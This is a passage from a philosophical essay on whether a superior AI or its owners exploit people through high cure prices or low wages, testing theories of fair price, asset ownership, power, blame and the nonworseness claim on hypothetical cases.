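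A competitive price still has to cover the seller's costs, including those that are easy to miss. Wertheimer describes a professional rescuer who charges $200 per rescue but spends so long looking for stranded cars that he averages only $20 an hour. In Cure, the easily missed cost is research. If the AI spent $1 billion finding the treatment and ten million patients buy it, each should pay $110, with $100 going towards the research and $10 towards the treatment itself. The actual price of $200,000 is about 1,800 times as much. By this standard, the AI exploits every patient it saves, even though each keeps four fifths of the surplus.

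The result in Hire depends on how many workers there are. If there are more jobs than workers, firms will compete for the worker until her wage is close to $100. If there are more workers than jobs, her wage will fall towards $2, and paying her $3 will not be exploitative. Cheap AI labour has the same effect as adding a huge number of workers. If AI can do the job for $5 an hour, a competitive firm will pay her no more than that, and if AI can do it for 20 cents, a wage of 20 cents counts as non-exploitative.

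Snyder raised this objection about human labour well before AI gave it more force, arguing that even extremely low wages will usually pass Wertheimer's test in a market with many unskilled workers. Defenders of the test accept this. Richard quotes the philosopher Jason Brennan on Unproductive Bob, who can produce only $1 of value an hour and so earns about $1. Brennan thinks nobody is taking advantage of Bob, because anyone who employs him gains so little. Wertheimer conceded that a competitive price might not be just, all things considered.

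Competition among AIs would lower both the price of cures and the wages for human work. A lone AI that sells a life-saving cure for $200,000 is an exploiter, while a firm that pays a cook 20 cents an hour is not. This makes more sense if exploitation concerns what one party does to another. It would be absurd if exploitation measured how badly someone ends up, because the patient is $800,000 better off and the cook cannot pay her rent. The AI makes $199,990 from each patient because she cannot buy the cure from anyone else, whereas the firm makes almost nothing from the cook and could not pay her more without giving her a gift. The cook may have a strong complaint about how her society distributes wealth, but she has little complaint against the firm.

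Still, a competitive price is not obviously a fair one, and Sample objected that Wertheimer never explained why it should be. Richard reconstructs a possible answer, that if any employer could afford to pay a fairer wage, competition would already have forced employers to offer it. But that shows only that nobody will pay more. Ferguson adds a counterexample in which one of a village's five butchers spends months learning to bake. His rolls cost more than they would if the other butchers baked too, yet he does not seem to be cheating anyone. An AI that finds a cure no one else could have found might claim the same right to profit from its work.

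Richard gives the example of a mining company that is the only employer in a remote village. If fairness means paying the competitive wage, the company exploits the villagers by paying them barely enough to live on. On another view, a price is unfair only when someone has interfered with competition. The company would then do nothing wrong if it had no rivals simply because the village is hard to reach, but it would if it kept rivals away with armed guards or friends in government. On this second view, an AI could fairly charge $200,000 for a cure as long as its only advantage was being cleverer than everyone else.

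### Profiting from skill and knowledge

Whether a superior AI may profit from being cleverer depends on what it does with its abilities. People often sell knowledge that others lack, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is mainly what universities do. People also profit from pressure on buyers without doing wrong. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and the shop does not exploit her by selling it. But if she were drowning and a passer-by demanded $100,000 to save her, most people would object. The encyclopedia suggests that the degree and source of the pressure both matter, and that the same is true of unequal information.

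Skill at making things adds to the surplus, while bargaining skill mostly moves it from one party to the other. Without the AI's research, there would be no cure for the patient to gain from. But suppose the AI becomes so good at reading patients that it can tell to the nearest $1,000 what each would pay. It could raise the price in Cure to $999,000, leaving the patient with a gain of $1,000, without making anyone healthier. Letting inventors profit encourages them to invent, but there is no similar reason to reward an AI for guessing how frightened someone is. The distinction isn't exact, since a good negotiator sometimes finds a deal that both sides prefer.

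Telling people more would not always help them. The patient would still pay $200,000 if she knew that the treatment cost $10, and the worker would still accept $3 an hour if she knew that the firm earned $100, because neither has a better alternative. The landowner in the valley sold his land for slightly more than it was worth at current rents, but he might have refused if he had known that the AI firm's data centres would raise them. Human investors often buy on better information than the seller has, and the tycoon who sells his painting without an appraisal is mainly to blame for his own loss, since he could have hired an expert. But if no human could have predicted the rise in rents, an expert could not have helped the landowner, which seems a good reason to hold the AI to a stricter standard.

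Wertheimer wanted prices that did not exploit defects in the other party's decision-making. It is unclear whether ordinary human judgement counts as defective when a person deals with a superior AI. If it does, nearly every private negotiation with such an AI is suspect, but if it doesn't, the AI may profit from any mistake that people normally make. Competitive markets are attractive partly because they make this question matter less, since a seller who has to match its rivals' posted price cannot charge a naive customer more than a shrewd one.

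### Where the standards agree

The four standards give these prices for Cure and Hire, under the earlier assumptions about the patient's wealth, the cost of research, the worker's needs and the supply of workers. The last column shows how the fair wage changes once AI can do the worker's job for $5 an hour.

| Standard | Cure (actual price $200,000) | Hire (actual wage $3) | Hire, if AI can do the work for $5 |
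|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | $500,005 | $51 | $3.50 |
| Basic needs | Any price that leaves her enough to live on | At least $4 | At least $4 |
| Nash, with logarithmic utility for the human | About $658,000 | About $28 | About $3.30 |
| Competitive market | About $110 | Close to $100 | About $5 |

The four standards give fair prices in Cure that differ by a factor of thousands, and all but the market standard would allow the AI to raise its price for a patient with $1.1 million. But under all four, $3 an hour is too little for work that earns the firm $100, at least when such workers are scarce, and desperation alone does not make a trade exploitative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Benn's definition, under which offering someone a thing she desperately needs at a reasonable price does not exploit her. Each of the four standards can be read as an attempt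 to define "reasonable".

None of these standards requires an employer to pay more than the work is worth to it. Equal division and Nash's solution only divide the surplus, a competitive employer wouldn't pay more than that value, and even Snyder asks an employer to give up only what it gains from the worker. If AI can do an hour's work for 20 cents, a fair wage for that hour is at most 20 cents by any of these standards.

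## Unjust starting positions, domination and the exploiter's attitude

All four standards judge a trade by its terms. But a cook who earns 20 cents an hour may object less to the wage than to how the AI firm came to own everything she needs, or to its power over her. Other people seem to care about these things too. Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *What exploitation is*, asked about 550 philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate short stories about buying and selling mugs, from 0 (not at all exploitative) to 100 (maximally exploitative). Ratings rose when one side gained more than the other and when one side had a monopoly, and when both were true they rose by more than the sum of the two effects. They were especially high if the stronger side's power came from an injustice, while disrespect and bad luck made much less difference. A survey can't settle what makes a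 trade wrong, but these results are a reason to consider more than the terms.

### Leaving with a share of the assets

The economist John Roemer traced exploitation to the ownership of productive assets. In *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?* (1985), he proposed that Marxists stop measuring exploitation by the labour workers give up and instead study the effects of unjust inequality in assets. His approach suits AI better than Marx's, because an hour of an AI's work is hardly comparable with an hour of a person's.

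Roemer (1992), in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, gives a test that divides society into two groups. One group exploits the other if three conditions hold:

1. The poorer group would be better off if it left society with its per-head share of the transferable productive assets, such as land and machines.
2. The richer group would be worse off with only its own per-head share.
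3. The richer group would be worse off if the poorer group left with only what it already owns.

The first two conditions detect unequal ownership. The last one checks that the rich gain from having the poor around.

Suppose that in a society of 100, ten people own an AI that produces 900 units of goods a day by itself. The other ninety own only their ability to work. Each of them could make 2 units a day alone or 5 with the AI's help, and the owners pay them 3. The owners do no work and keep the other 2 units from each worker, or 180 in all, which brings their total to 1,080. If everyone had an equal share of the AI, each share would produce 9 units a day, and anyone who worked with it would make another 5.

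| | Each worker has | Each owner has |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 108 |
| Workers leave with what they own | 2 | 90 |
| Workers leave with a per-head share of the AI | 14 | 9 (14 if the owners also work) |

All three conditions hold, so this is what Roemer calls capitalist exploitation. With an equal share, the workers would have 14 units each instead of 3, and the owners would do far worse. The owners would also lose 18 units each if the workers left and took nothing with them.

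The verdict changes if the workers can take only what they already own, since they would then have 2 units each instead of 3. Roemer uses this version to test for feudal exploitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, serfs would have counted as exploited under this test if the lord's protection was worth nothing to them, because they could have left with their own land and labour and stopped paying him. The ninety workers are not in that position. Someone who defends trade with AI by saying people would be worse off without it is in effect applying the feudal test, and so takes the present ownership of the AI for granted.

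Roemer also describes socialist exploitation. The test for it imagines people leaving with an equal share of everyone's talents as well as of the transferable assets. This test would detect inequality in a society where everyone had equal access to machines but some people had scarcer skills.

Capitalist exploitation doesn't require anyone to be desperate. In one of Roemer's examples, Andrea has a big machine and Bob has a small one. Bob could support himself on his own machine, but Andrea offers him the same living for less work if he uses hers, and she lives on the profits. Roemer thinks she exploits him, but only if it was unjust for her to have the bigger machine. His test therefore needs a theory of who should own what. Someone who thinks the ten owners deserve their AI because they built it can accept all the figures in the table and still deny that the workers have a complaint.

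### When people have nothing to add

Suppose the AI improves until people add nothing to its output. The owners now have 90 units each and no longer hire the ninety, who can still make 2 units each alone. With a per-head share of the AI, the ninety would still be better off (11 units each instead of 2) and the owners would still be worse off. But the owners would lose nothing if the ninety left with only what they own, so Roemer's last condition fails. The owners no longer exploit the ninety but only exclude them from what the AI produces, and the ninety are a third poorer than they were as exploited workers.

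The line between exploiting a worker and not hiring her can be very fine. If a worker could make 2.01 units with the AI's help and the owners paid her 2.005, they would gain 0.005 units from her and would count as exploiting her. Her main complaint would be that she has about 2 units when an equal share of the AI would give her about 11, and she would have the same complaint if they had not hired her. As human work becomes less useful, exploitation explains less of what is wrong with unequal ownership of AI. Exploitation can continue after people have lost their jobs, though, if they own something else that the AI's owners want. The AI that sells the treatment in Cure gains from its patients' savings and doesn't need their work.

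Even without automation, inequality can outlast exploitation. In *Exploitation, inequality, and power*, Veneziani (2008) added saving to a simple model of Roemer's, in which exploited people work longer than it takes to produce what they consume. If people cared about the future as much as the present, the poor worked less over time and the rich worked more. Exploitation almost disappeared, but the rich remained richer. Veneziani concludes that unequal ownership is not enough to explain lasting exploitation, and that a definition of exploitation also has to mention power.

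### Whether an AI's abilities are an asset or a talent

When people own an AI, its abilities are clearly a transferable asset, since the owners can sell it or license copies. The abilities of an AI that owns itself are harder to classify. Suppose ten such AIs replace the ten owners and each produces 90 units. If their abilities are transferable assets, the earlier figures still apply and the AIs exploit the workers in the capitalist sense. If their abilities are talents, the workers could leave with a share of the chips but not of the software that makes the chips useful. They might then make little more than 2 units each, less than the 3 they earn now, in which case the AIs would exploit them only in the socialist sense.

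The classification matters because Roemer treats the two kinds of inequality differently. In *A General Definition and Taxonomy of Exploitation*, a chapter of his 1982 book, he says that socialism is meant to end unequal rewards for owning property but not for ability. He also asks how people could pool their talents without destroying them. This is a serious difficulty for humans, since a surgeon cannot hand over part of her skill. Software can be copied without taking anything from the original, so an AI's abilities are easier to share than most land.

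The law can make almost anything transferable, so the fact that an AI's skills can be transferred does not show that they should be treated as assets. A slave's skills could be sold along with her, but they were still hers. If a self-owning AI had a similar moral claim to its own mind, the ease of copying that mind would not settle who was entitled to the copies.

Whichever view is right, an AI could become a capitalist exploiter by investing what it earned. Roemer describes an entrepreneur who turns the income from a rare skill into capital and later lives on the returns, and a highly paid technician who spends everything she earns. He counts only the entrepreneur as a capitalist exploiter. An AI that spent its income on electricity would resemble the technician, while one that bought most of the world's land and factories would resemble the entrepreneur, even if it had earned all the money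 through skilled work.

### How the price came to be so low

The philosopher Hillel Steiner also starts from injustice, but he applies his test to single trades. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, one party exploits another if, because of an earlier injustice, it gains more from their trade and the other gains less than they otherwise would. The exploiter need not have committed the injustice. In Hire, whether $3 an hour is exploitative depends on why the worker's only alternative is $2. If her skills are not worth much, or if AI firms beat her former employer in fair competition, the wage is not exploitative, however much more the firm could afford. It is exploitative if someone unlawfully closed the businesses that would have paid her $30.

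An AI firm could therefore exploit people even if it had wronged no one before trading with them. In the valley example, the firm paid a good price for its land, but the seller's grandfather had cheated the households' grandparents out of it. The households would not owe the firm rent if their grandparents had kept the land, so by Steiner's test the firm exploits them.

However, an injustice in the history of AI wealth makes a later trade exploitative only if it affects the price. Suppose the ten owners trained their AI on recordings of the other ninety at work, without permission, and owe each of them 1 unit a day for this. A worker would be entitled to that unit whether or not she took a job with the owners, so she would still accept any wage above 2. Failing to pay her for the recordings is a separate wrong, which makes the wage of 3 exploitative only if the extra income would have let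 her hold out for more. Suppose instead that the owners had seized land on which each worker could have made 4 units alone. Nobody who still had that land would work for 3, so the low wage results directly from the seizure.

It may also be unclear whether the first acquisition was unjust. In a 2017 survey of theories of exploitation, Vrousalis imagines two people who live on common land and have 5 units each. One encloses the land and hires the other, whose work produces 96 more units. The new owner keeps 95 of these and pays the worker 1, so the owner ends up with 100 and the worker with 6. If claiming common property is just whenever it leaves nobody worse off, the enclosure was just and there is no exploitation by Steiner's test. Vrousalis thinks the contract is exploitative, and points out that the two could have had 53 units each. An AI firm might acquire its first wealth in a similar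 way, for example by claiming minerals on the seabed and leaving everyone else very slightly better off.

Steiner's test could also be too broad. Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, quotes Steven Walt's objection that most property has some injustice in its past, so most unequal trades would count as exploitation. The land, metals and money behind a large AI firm would almost certainly have such a past. But it might be impossible to work out who lost from that injustice, or how much it lowered a particular worker's wage.

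Matt Zwolinski argues that an earlier injustice is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation. Someone stranded in the desert because she planned badly has suffered no injustice, but a rescuer who demands everything she owns still exploits her. If an arsonist burns down a house and a builder charges the normal price to rebuild it, the builder profits from an injustice without exploiting the owner.

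Vrousalis makes the first of these points with his Pit case. A man finds a woman in a pit and could easily get her out. He offers to do so only if she pays him a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract, and she signs. Vrousalis thinks this is as clear a case of exploitation as there could be, and we can judge it without knowing how she fell in. Similarly, the patient's illness in Cure may be nobody's fault, but that hardly seems to make the AI's price acceptable.

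Defenders of Steiner's approach have two replies. The first is that justice requires people to help others in serious danger, whatever caused the danger, so the man in Pit acts unjustly when he threatens to leave. This reply would cover Cure if the patient had a right to the treatment at a reasonable price. But it doesn't help much when someone has caused her own trouble, unless people can commit injustices against themselves.

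The other reply is that people who knowingly bring trouble on themselves are not exploited when others profit from it. Ferguson (2015), in *Exploitation and Disadvantage*, supports this by appealing to moral hazard, which is also a problem for the basic-needs standard. A patient might turn down cheap health insurance because she expected the AI to treat her at cost if she fell ill. But the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's distinction between what people are responsible for and how much they should lose by it suggests a middle position. The AI could charge this patient more than someone who had been unlucky, but not take everything she has.

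Responsibility matters less when nobody could have foreseen the risk. If a translator trained for ten years before AI took over her profession, her choice to do so gives an employer no reason to pay her less than a fair wage.

### Power over the other party

Roemer found that he also needed to address power. The philosopher Jon Elster imagined two groups with equal assets who never trade. One group, the puritans, works hard only because its members enjoy looking down on their lazy neighbours. The neighbours are lazy only because they blame hard work for the puritans' grim way of life. If the neighbours left, they would be better off and the puritans worse off, so Roemer's three conditions count the puritans as exploiters, although they take nothing from anyone.

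To rule out such cases, Roemer sometimes added that exploiters must dominate the people they exploit. As Veneziani points out, Roemer never defined domination precisely, and it fitted awkwardly into a theory about property. Roemer later required instead that exploiters gain from the labour of the exploited. This requirement covers trades like Hire, but not obviously Cure, where the AI wants the patient's money.

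Vrousalis puts domination at the centre of his theory. He thinks one person exploits another when, to enrich himself, he uses his power over her to get her to act. Doctors also have power over their patients, but a good doctor uses it to help them look after their health. The worker in Hire accepts $3 because the firm controls the only better-paid work she can get, and the firm uses this control to make money. For Vrousalis, a fair price does not settle whether an offer is exploitative, because a fair offer can still leave the other person at the seller's mercy and an unfair one may not.

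The philosopher Richard Arneson replies that using someone's weakness for profit is not wrong unless the gains are unfairly divided. A shop that sells a hungry customer a sandwich at a fair price profits from her hunger without doing anything wrong. Ferguson tests the same idea on the pit case. If the man offers to pull the woman out for a fair price, few people would say he exploits her, even though she is just as much in his power. This suggests that the original case looked exploitative partly because of the million-euro price, not just because the woman was in the pit.

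Vrousalis could answer that a million euros might be a fair price if the woman were to blame. Ferguson imagines that the man sealed and fenced off the pit and posted his rescue price on the fence, but she climbed over and jumped in on purpose. If the price is fair because she ignored the warnings, and he still exploits her, then exploitation can be fair. But someone can avoid this conclusion by denying either that her recklessness makes the price fair or that he exploits her.

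Arneson's reply seems right about single trades. An AI that sold Cure at the competitive price of $110 would have as much power over each patient as one that charged $200,000, but it would be strange to accuse it of exploiting them. The patients might still have reason to worry about depending on it, and that worry could grow with the number of people it treated. In *Exploatering och social underordning* ("Exploitation and social subordination"), Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) make a similar point about employers. They describe a factory owner who could impose terrible conditions on a desperate worker but offers her a safe job, a 40-hour week and a living wage, and makes no profit from her. He has the same power over her as a sweatshop owner would. A theory that says this power makes exploitation wrong could not explain why the sweatshop owner's treatment of her is worse.

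Malmqvist and Szigeti define exploitation as gaining excessively from someone who cannot reasonably refuse. A remote desert café that sells water at the ordinary price to a hiker dying of thirst does not exploit him, because its gain is moderate. A dealer who sells an absurdly expensive used car to a customer who can't be bothered to look elsewhere does not exploit him either, because the customer could easily have refused. When both conditions hold, Malmqvist and Szigeti think the exploiter treats the other person as an inferior, letting her pursue her own aims only as far as this serves his.

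Gilabert's *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity* also combines power with distribution. He argues that an employer exploits workers by using greater power to get more from them than solidarity would justify. On his account, exploitation is worse if the imbalance of power arose unjustly, especially if the employer helped to make the workers weak, but it does not require an unjust origin. These combined accounts match the survey's results fairly well. But they still need a standard for when a gain is excessive, so they don't avoid the problem of finding a fair price.

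An AI could meet these conditions without feeling anything about the people it traded with. It would only need to control something they could not do without, and to set its terms by how badly they needed it. An AI that owned itself would hold this power alone, but if someone else owns the AI, the power may be the owner's. An owner who can change the AI's prices or switch it off has power over its customers, even if he never looks at the prices.

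### What the exploiter believes

Ferguson agrees with Arneson that exploitation requires unfairness, but doubts that unfairness is enough. A return bus ticket costs him $5 whether it is sunny or he is late for a class in the rain, but the trip's value to him changes from day to day. So on most days the gains are not divided fairly. Sometimes he gains too much and sometimes the bus company does. If every unfair trade were exploitation, nearly everyone would be an exploiter, and often nobody could tell which party to blame.

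He therefore adds a condition about the exploiter's state of mind. On his account, A exploits B if A gains unfairly from B and A either believes that this gain wrongs B or is to blame for not realising that it does.

Ferguson chose this wording after rejecting several stricter ones. Exploiters do not have to intend the unfairness. A company might open a shop in a poor region for strategic reasons, foreseeing that it will underpay the staff but not caring about the savings. Exploiters also do not have to know that the trade is unfair, since knowledge requires good reasons and they may believe it for bad ones. Someone who charges $151 for an apple, and believes this is unfair only because they think it is wrong to charge odd-numbered prices on Tuesdays, is still to blame. Exploiters may even think of the wrong as something other than unfairness. An employer who had read Vrousalis might believe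 that he wronged his workers by dominating them, while mistakenly thinking that he paid them fairly.

A superior AI would have less excuse than the bus company. It could closely estimate what each customer would pay and what each worker would accept, so it would usually know which side was gaining more. In Hire, it would know how little of the surplus the worker got. If it also had a good grasp of human morality, it would almost certainly see that she had a complaint.

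But an AI may not be able to believe that it is wronging someone, in the sense that matters for blame. One could infer its beliefs, like its preferences, from what it reliably says and does. An AI that could explain why a price was unfair, predict that people would resent it, and hide its profit margin for that reason would then have the relevant belief. Someone who thinks blame requires consciousness, or an ability to feel guilt, would find this insufficient. On that view, an AI could take an unfair gain but could not exploit anyone in Ferguson's sense.

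The AI's owners could still be exploiters. An owner who keeps the money while knowing that the AI underpays people satisfies Ferguson's condition. An owner who avoids reading the AI's contracts probably satisfies it too, because he is to blame for his ignorance. Ferguson doubts that would-be exploiters could often escape the charge by staying uninformed. An owner who made a serious effort to check the prices and was misled would not be an exploiter, but the trade would still be unfair. The worker could reasonably ask for the missing wages without accusing him of exploitation. Ferguson has since moved further from explaining exploitation by unfair shares. *Exploitation's grounding problem* (Ferguson 2025) argues that valid consent overrides the wrong of an unfair division.

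### The AI or the people who profit

Many people who might profit from an AI's trades fall between an owner who sets the wages and one who knows nothing about them. *Exploitation and Joint Action* (Malmqvist and Szigeti, 2019) examines how third parties can benefit from exploitation. In its main example, an elderly man pays a newly arrived migrant very little to do his housework, knowing that she has few other ways to earn a living. The paper then presents three versions of the example in which the man has a son.

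In the first version, the son receives some of the money his father has saved as a surprise gift, without knowing where it came from. In the second, he keeps demanding money and tells his father to cut his costs, saying he doesn't care how. In the third, he lives at home, finds the worker, interprets for his father and enjoys the clean house. Malmqvist and Szigeti argue that only the son who lives at home is an exploiter, because he and his father act together, meaning they share an intention, adjust what they do to each other, and both know this. The son who receives the gift is innocent. The demanding son deserves blame for knowingly contributing to a wrong, but he does not plan the arrangement or carry it out.

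A fourth possibility is that the person who makes the deal is only acting for someone else, for example by following orders. The exploiter is then whoever gave the orders. Each of these roles has a counterpart in an AI firm that underpays the worker in Hire.

| Beneficiary of the $3 wage | Closest case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who sets the wage and has the AI carry it out | Proxy | Exploits her directly |
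| Manager who finds workers for the AI and helps it negotiate | Son at home | Exploits her together with the AI, if the AI can share intentions |
| Investor who demands higher profits, however the AI gets them | Demanding son | Contributes to the exploitation but is not an exploiter |
| Pensioner whose fund owns shares in the firm and who knows nothing about its wages | Son who receives a gift | Innocent, at least until she finds out |

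These beneficiaries would also owe the worker different things. Malmqvist and Szigeti think that someone who acts with an exploiter should give up the money and also acknowledge that he took part in the wrong. The demanding son should give up what he received and probably pass it on to the worker. The innocent son arguably has to help put things right once he learns where his gift came from, although philosophers disagree about whether merely benefiting from a wrong creates such a duty.

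The comparison is least convincing for an owner who tells an AI to maximise profits and ignores how it does so. He resembles the demanding son, who is not an exploiter because his father decided how to find the money. But the father could have refused, or cut back on his own spending. If the AI is not responsible for its choices, nobody else's decision comes between the owner's instruction and the worker's wage. It then makes more sense to treat the AI as his proxy, and hold him responsible for the bargains he could have expected it to make, than to say that he merely contributes to exploitation that nobody commits. The more responsible the AI is for its own choices, the more closely he resembles the demanding son.

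An AI that owned itself would have no other owner to answer for it. Under Roemer's and Steiner's tests, it could still be an exploiter, because those tests depend on who owns what and how the price came about, not on what anyone believes. Under Ferguson's, it could be one only if it could be blameworthy. If it couldn't, the worker in Hire would still be owed a better wage, but she could not accuse anyone of exploiting her unless a human had knowingly helped to underpay her.

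## Whether an unfair trade can be worse than no trade

If someone says the AI firm in Hire owes the worker more than $3 an hour, the firm can reply that it did not have to hire her. If it had bought more computers instead, she would still be earning $2 an hour, and few people would have accused it of exploiting her. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, imagines two electronics companies that face a similar choice. Apple makes its products in Chinese sweatshops, and Mapple makes them in highly automated factories in California. People condemn Apple and praise Mapple, although only Apple does anything for poor workers. Superior AI would let almost every employer automate as Mapple does.

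### Four claims that cannot all be true

The firm's answer is hard to dismiss because each of these claims about Hire seems true:

1. It is permissible for the firm not to hire the worker.
2. It is wrong for the firm to hire her for $3 an hour.
3. Hiring her for $3 an hour is morally better than not hiring her.
4. Any option that is morally better than a permissible one is also permissible.

These claims contradict each other. If not hiring her is permissible, and hiring her for $3 is better than not hiring her, then hiring her for $3 must also be permissible, so it cannot be wrong. Ferguson calls this the paradox of exploitation.

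The nonworseness claim supports ranking the $3 job above no job. Wertheimer formulated it as a defence that someone accused of unfair trading might give, though he did not accept it himself. It says that trading cannot be morally worse than not trading when both sides consent, both end up better off than they would without the trade, the trade harms nobody else, and the stronger side had a right not to trade. Because this allows the two to be equally good, the contradiction needs a slightly stronger final premise, that any option no worse than a permissible one is permissible.

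The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks a morality that rejected the claim would be "perverse", because it would require people to do things that left everyone affected worse off. If the firm avoided exploiting the worker by not hiring her, she would lose $1 an hour, the firm would lose $97, and nobody would gain.

### Accepting the trade

Zwolinski avoids the contradiction by denying that such trades are wrong. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, traces how his position hardened. In 2007 Zwolinski argued mainly that outsiders should not do things that make sweatshop workers lose their jobs. He left it to critics to explain why an employer who helps poor workers a little should owe them more than people who do nothing for them. A year later he argued that it would be unfair to give an extra duty to someone already doing more than morality required. In 2012 he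 and Benjamin Powell added that workers could waive any such duty to get the job.

Powell and Zwolinski also discuss a boat owner who demands $10,000 to rescue a drowning person, and according to Faraci even they seem to find this wrong. If the nonworseness claim is true, the demand can be wrong only because the owner has a duty to rescue. Faraci thinks it would be wrong even without that duty. But this intuition is hard to test, because nearly everyone believes the owner does have that duty.

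Faraci has a better reply to the argument about waiving. Suppose someone owes you $100 but offers you only $50, and you accept because you have no way to make him pay the rest. He still owes you the other $50. The same could be true of a worker who accepts $3 because she cannot get the firm to pay what it owes her. Her acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the firm owed her no more than $3, although the example does not show that it owed her more.

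Kates objects to the waiver for a different reason. When there are more workers than jobs, someone who gives up her claim to a fair wage makes it harder for the others to insist on theirs. He thinks she therefore ought not to waive it, even if people can usually release others from their obligations. The effect on other workers would be strongest where AI had left many people competing for a few jobs.

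### No right to refuse

The contradiction also disappears if refusing to trade is wrong. In *The Exploitation Problem*, Horton (2019) asks whether we should leave people to suffer rather than exploit them. Muñoz describes Horton's main example in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*. Bob needs $1,000 for a procedure to save his eyesight. You could give him the money, keep it, or make him work for it in your sweatshop 16 hours a day for 100 days straight. Since that much work is worth far more than $1,000 to you, you could also offer him much easier terms and still break even. Horton thinks it is wrong to let someone suffer a significant harm if you could spare them without making yourself or anyone else worse off and without violating any moral constraint. On this view, keeping the money and exploiting Bob are both wrong, but exploiting him is the better of the two.

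Cure fits this argument well. The patient will die without the treatment, and the AI loses nothing by selling it to her for $10, or for $110 if it needs to recover its research costs. If Horton is right, the AI may not turn her away, so it cannot defend a price of $200,000 by pointing out that it could have sold her nothing.

In *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation*, Berkey discusses a very similar case, in which a man buys a dose of a life-saving drug for $10 and demands 90 percent of a patient's future income for it. Berkey thinks the man must provide the drug at a reasonable price, and that he wrongs the patient by providing only part of the benefit he owes her. If $110 is a reasonable price in Cure, the AI owes the patient a net benefit of $999,890. If it charges $200,000, it gives her only $800,000 of that.

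Muñoz objects that a break-even deal may not be available. In Hong Kong, many foreign domestic workers work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave the country if they lose a job and cannot find another within two weeks. This seems exploitative, but the government probably has little idea which terms would leave Hong Kong no worse off than if it admitted nobody. Under Horton's principle, it would then have no duty to offer better terms. A superior AI would rarely have this excuse, since it could estimate its costs closely and offer almost any price. If its owner had told it to charge $200,000 or refuse to sell, the AI might have no better option, but the owner would still have one.

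Muñoz also mentions that some favours may be optional even when they leave the giver no worse off, such as donating bone marrow for full compensation. But an AI that runs one more copy of itself to treat a patient gives up nothing comparable to the control over her own body that a marrow donor gives up. A duty to make every break-even deal that would prevent serious harm could still be enormous for an AI, because it might be able to make millions of such deals.

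The duty would do less for workers. Horton's principle covers only costless help, so although it gives people a strong claim to what AI can make cheaply, it doesn't require firms to hire them for work that AI can do for less than a living wage. In Hire, the firm would break even at a wage of $100, so it could pay the $4 an hour the worker needs to live on. If AI can do the same work for $5 an hour, the firm can still hire her at a living wage without losing money. But once AI can do it for 20 cents, paying her $4 costs the firm $3.80 an hour more than using AI, and the principle no longer requires it to hire her.

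Berkey defends a broader duty in *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* (2019). A clothing company can open a factory in the United States, China or Bangladesh. On some scale of well-being, the new jobs would raise American workers from 50 to 55, Chinese workers from 15 to 22, and Bangladeshi workers from 13 to 16. Berkey concludes that the company may not simply choose the American town, though most people think it may. If the company may do nothing for the poor, he argues, then nobody can object to the Bangladeshi factory out of concern for the poor, because they would be worse off without it. Rich multinationals typically benefit from the global injustice that keeps these workers poor, so they must employ some of them on decent terms or help them in another way. Giving the jobs to Americans would be like using the last dose of a life-saving drug to relieve someone's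 back pain.

This is a lot to accept, since even most critics of sweatshops think companies are free to keep production at home. Still, the duty adapts better than Horton's to an economy in which AI does most of the work, because a firm that had no use for human labour could meet it by giving people cash instead of jobs. The argument would apply to AI firms only if they benefited from an injustice that made people poor. Berkey leaves open whether a firm itself has duties or only its members do, and anyone who doubts that an AI can have moral duties could likewise assign them to its owners.

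### Worse than nothing

Another response is to deny that an unfair trade is better than no trade. Faraci thinks the nonworseness claim looks obvious only because its defenders confuse different questions. A "morally worse" trade could mean one with a worse outcome or one that is a more wrongful act. Many people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others, even though the outcome would be better. Similarly, the outcome could be better when the worker earns $3 than when she earns $2, even though the firm acts wrongly only when she earns $3.

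The firm can pay the worker fairly, but an outsider may only be able to block the job or allow it. In that case, the outsider should probably allow it. People who conclude from this that the firm does nothing wrong are confusing its options with the outsider's.

Finally, Faraci thinks defenders of the claim forget that values other than welfare also matter. It would be bizarre to say that people may give nothing to charity, but that anyone who gives at all must give 10 percent of her income. If charity matters only because it helps people, giving a little cannot be worse than giving nothing. But a firm that hires someone both helps her and creates a gain with her, which raises a question of fairness that would not arise if they had never met.

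A person who judges acts by their results can accept this too. Faraci describes a theory on which fairness matters more than welfare for anyone who could have both, and welfare matters more for anyone who has to choose between them. The firm could raise the worker's income and treat her fairly, so for the firm, paying her $3 is worse than not hiring her. An outsider can only block the job or allow it, so for the outsider, the $3 wage is better than no job. Faraci admits he chose these weights to produce this result, and only wants to show the position is consistent.

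Kates thinks this is unfair to Zwolinski's side. Defenders of low market wages say that a wage is fair if the worker accepts it and has no better option, not that fairness is unimportant. Insisting that $3 is unfair assumes what they deny.

Ferguson's own solution is to weaken the nonworseness claim. He thinks that if two people could make a trade that benefited them both, at least one such trade must be better than no trade, but not all of them need be. The firm's best option would be to pay a fair wage, its second best would be not to hire the worker, and its worst would be to pay her $3. The $3 wage is worse than not hiring her because the firm could have paid her fairly and chose not to.

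The worker might find this ranking insulting. If the firm refuses to pay more than $3, she would much rather have the job than be told that leaving her with $2 would have been morally better. The solution also has an odd implication for AI. Ferguson thinks that where a mutually beneficial trade is possible and permissible, at least one of the available prices must be fair. Suppose a developer trains its AI so that it cannot offer anyone more than $3. If $3 is the only wage the AI can pay, that wage seems to count as fair. The natural response is to judge the developer, who could have built an AI that paid more. So applying Ferguson's test to an AI requires asking who could have made the better offer, which may be the developer rather than the AI.

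### Better but still wrong

Muñoz accepts that the unfair trade is no worse than refusing, but denies that this makes it permissible. He uses another example of Horton's. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can hold open a small gap and save one of them, or a larger gap and save both, but either way the building will crush your arms. It is permissible to keep your arms and save neither child. But if you do sacrifice your arms, it would be wrong to save only one child, even though saving one is surely no worse than saving none.

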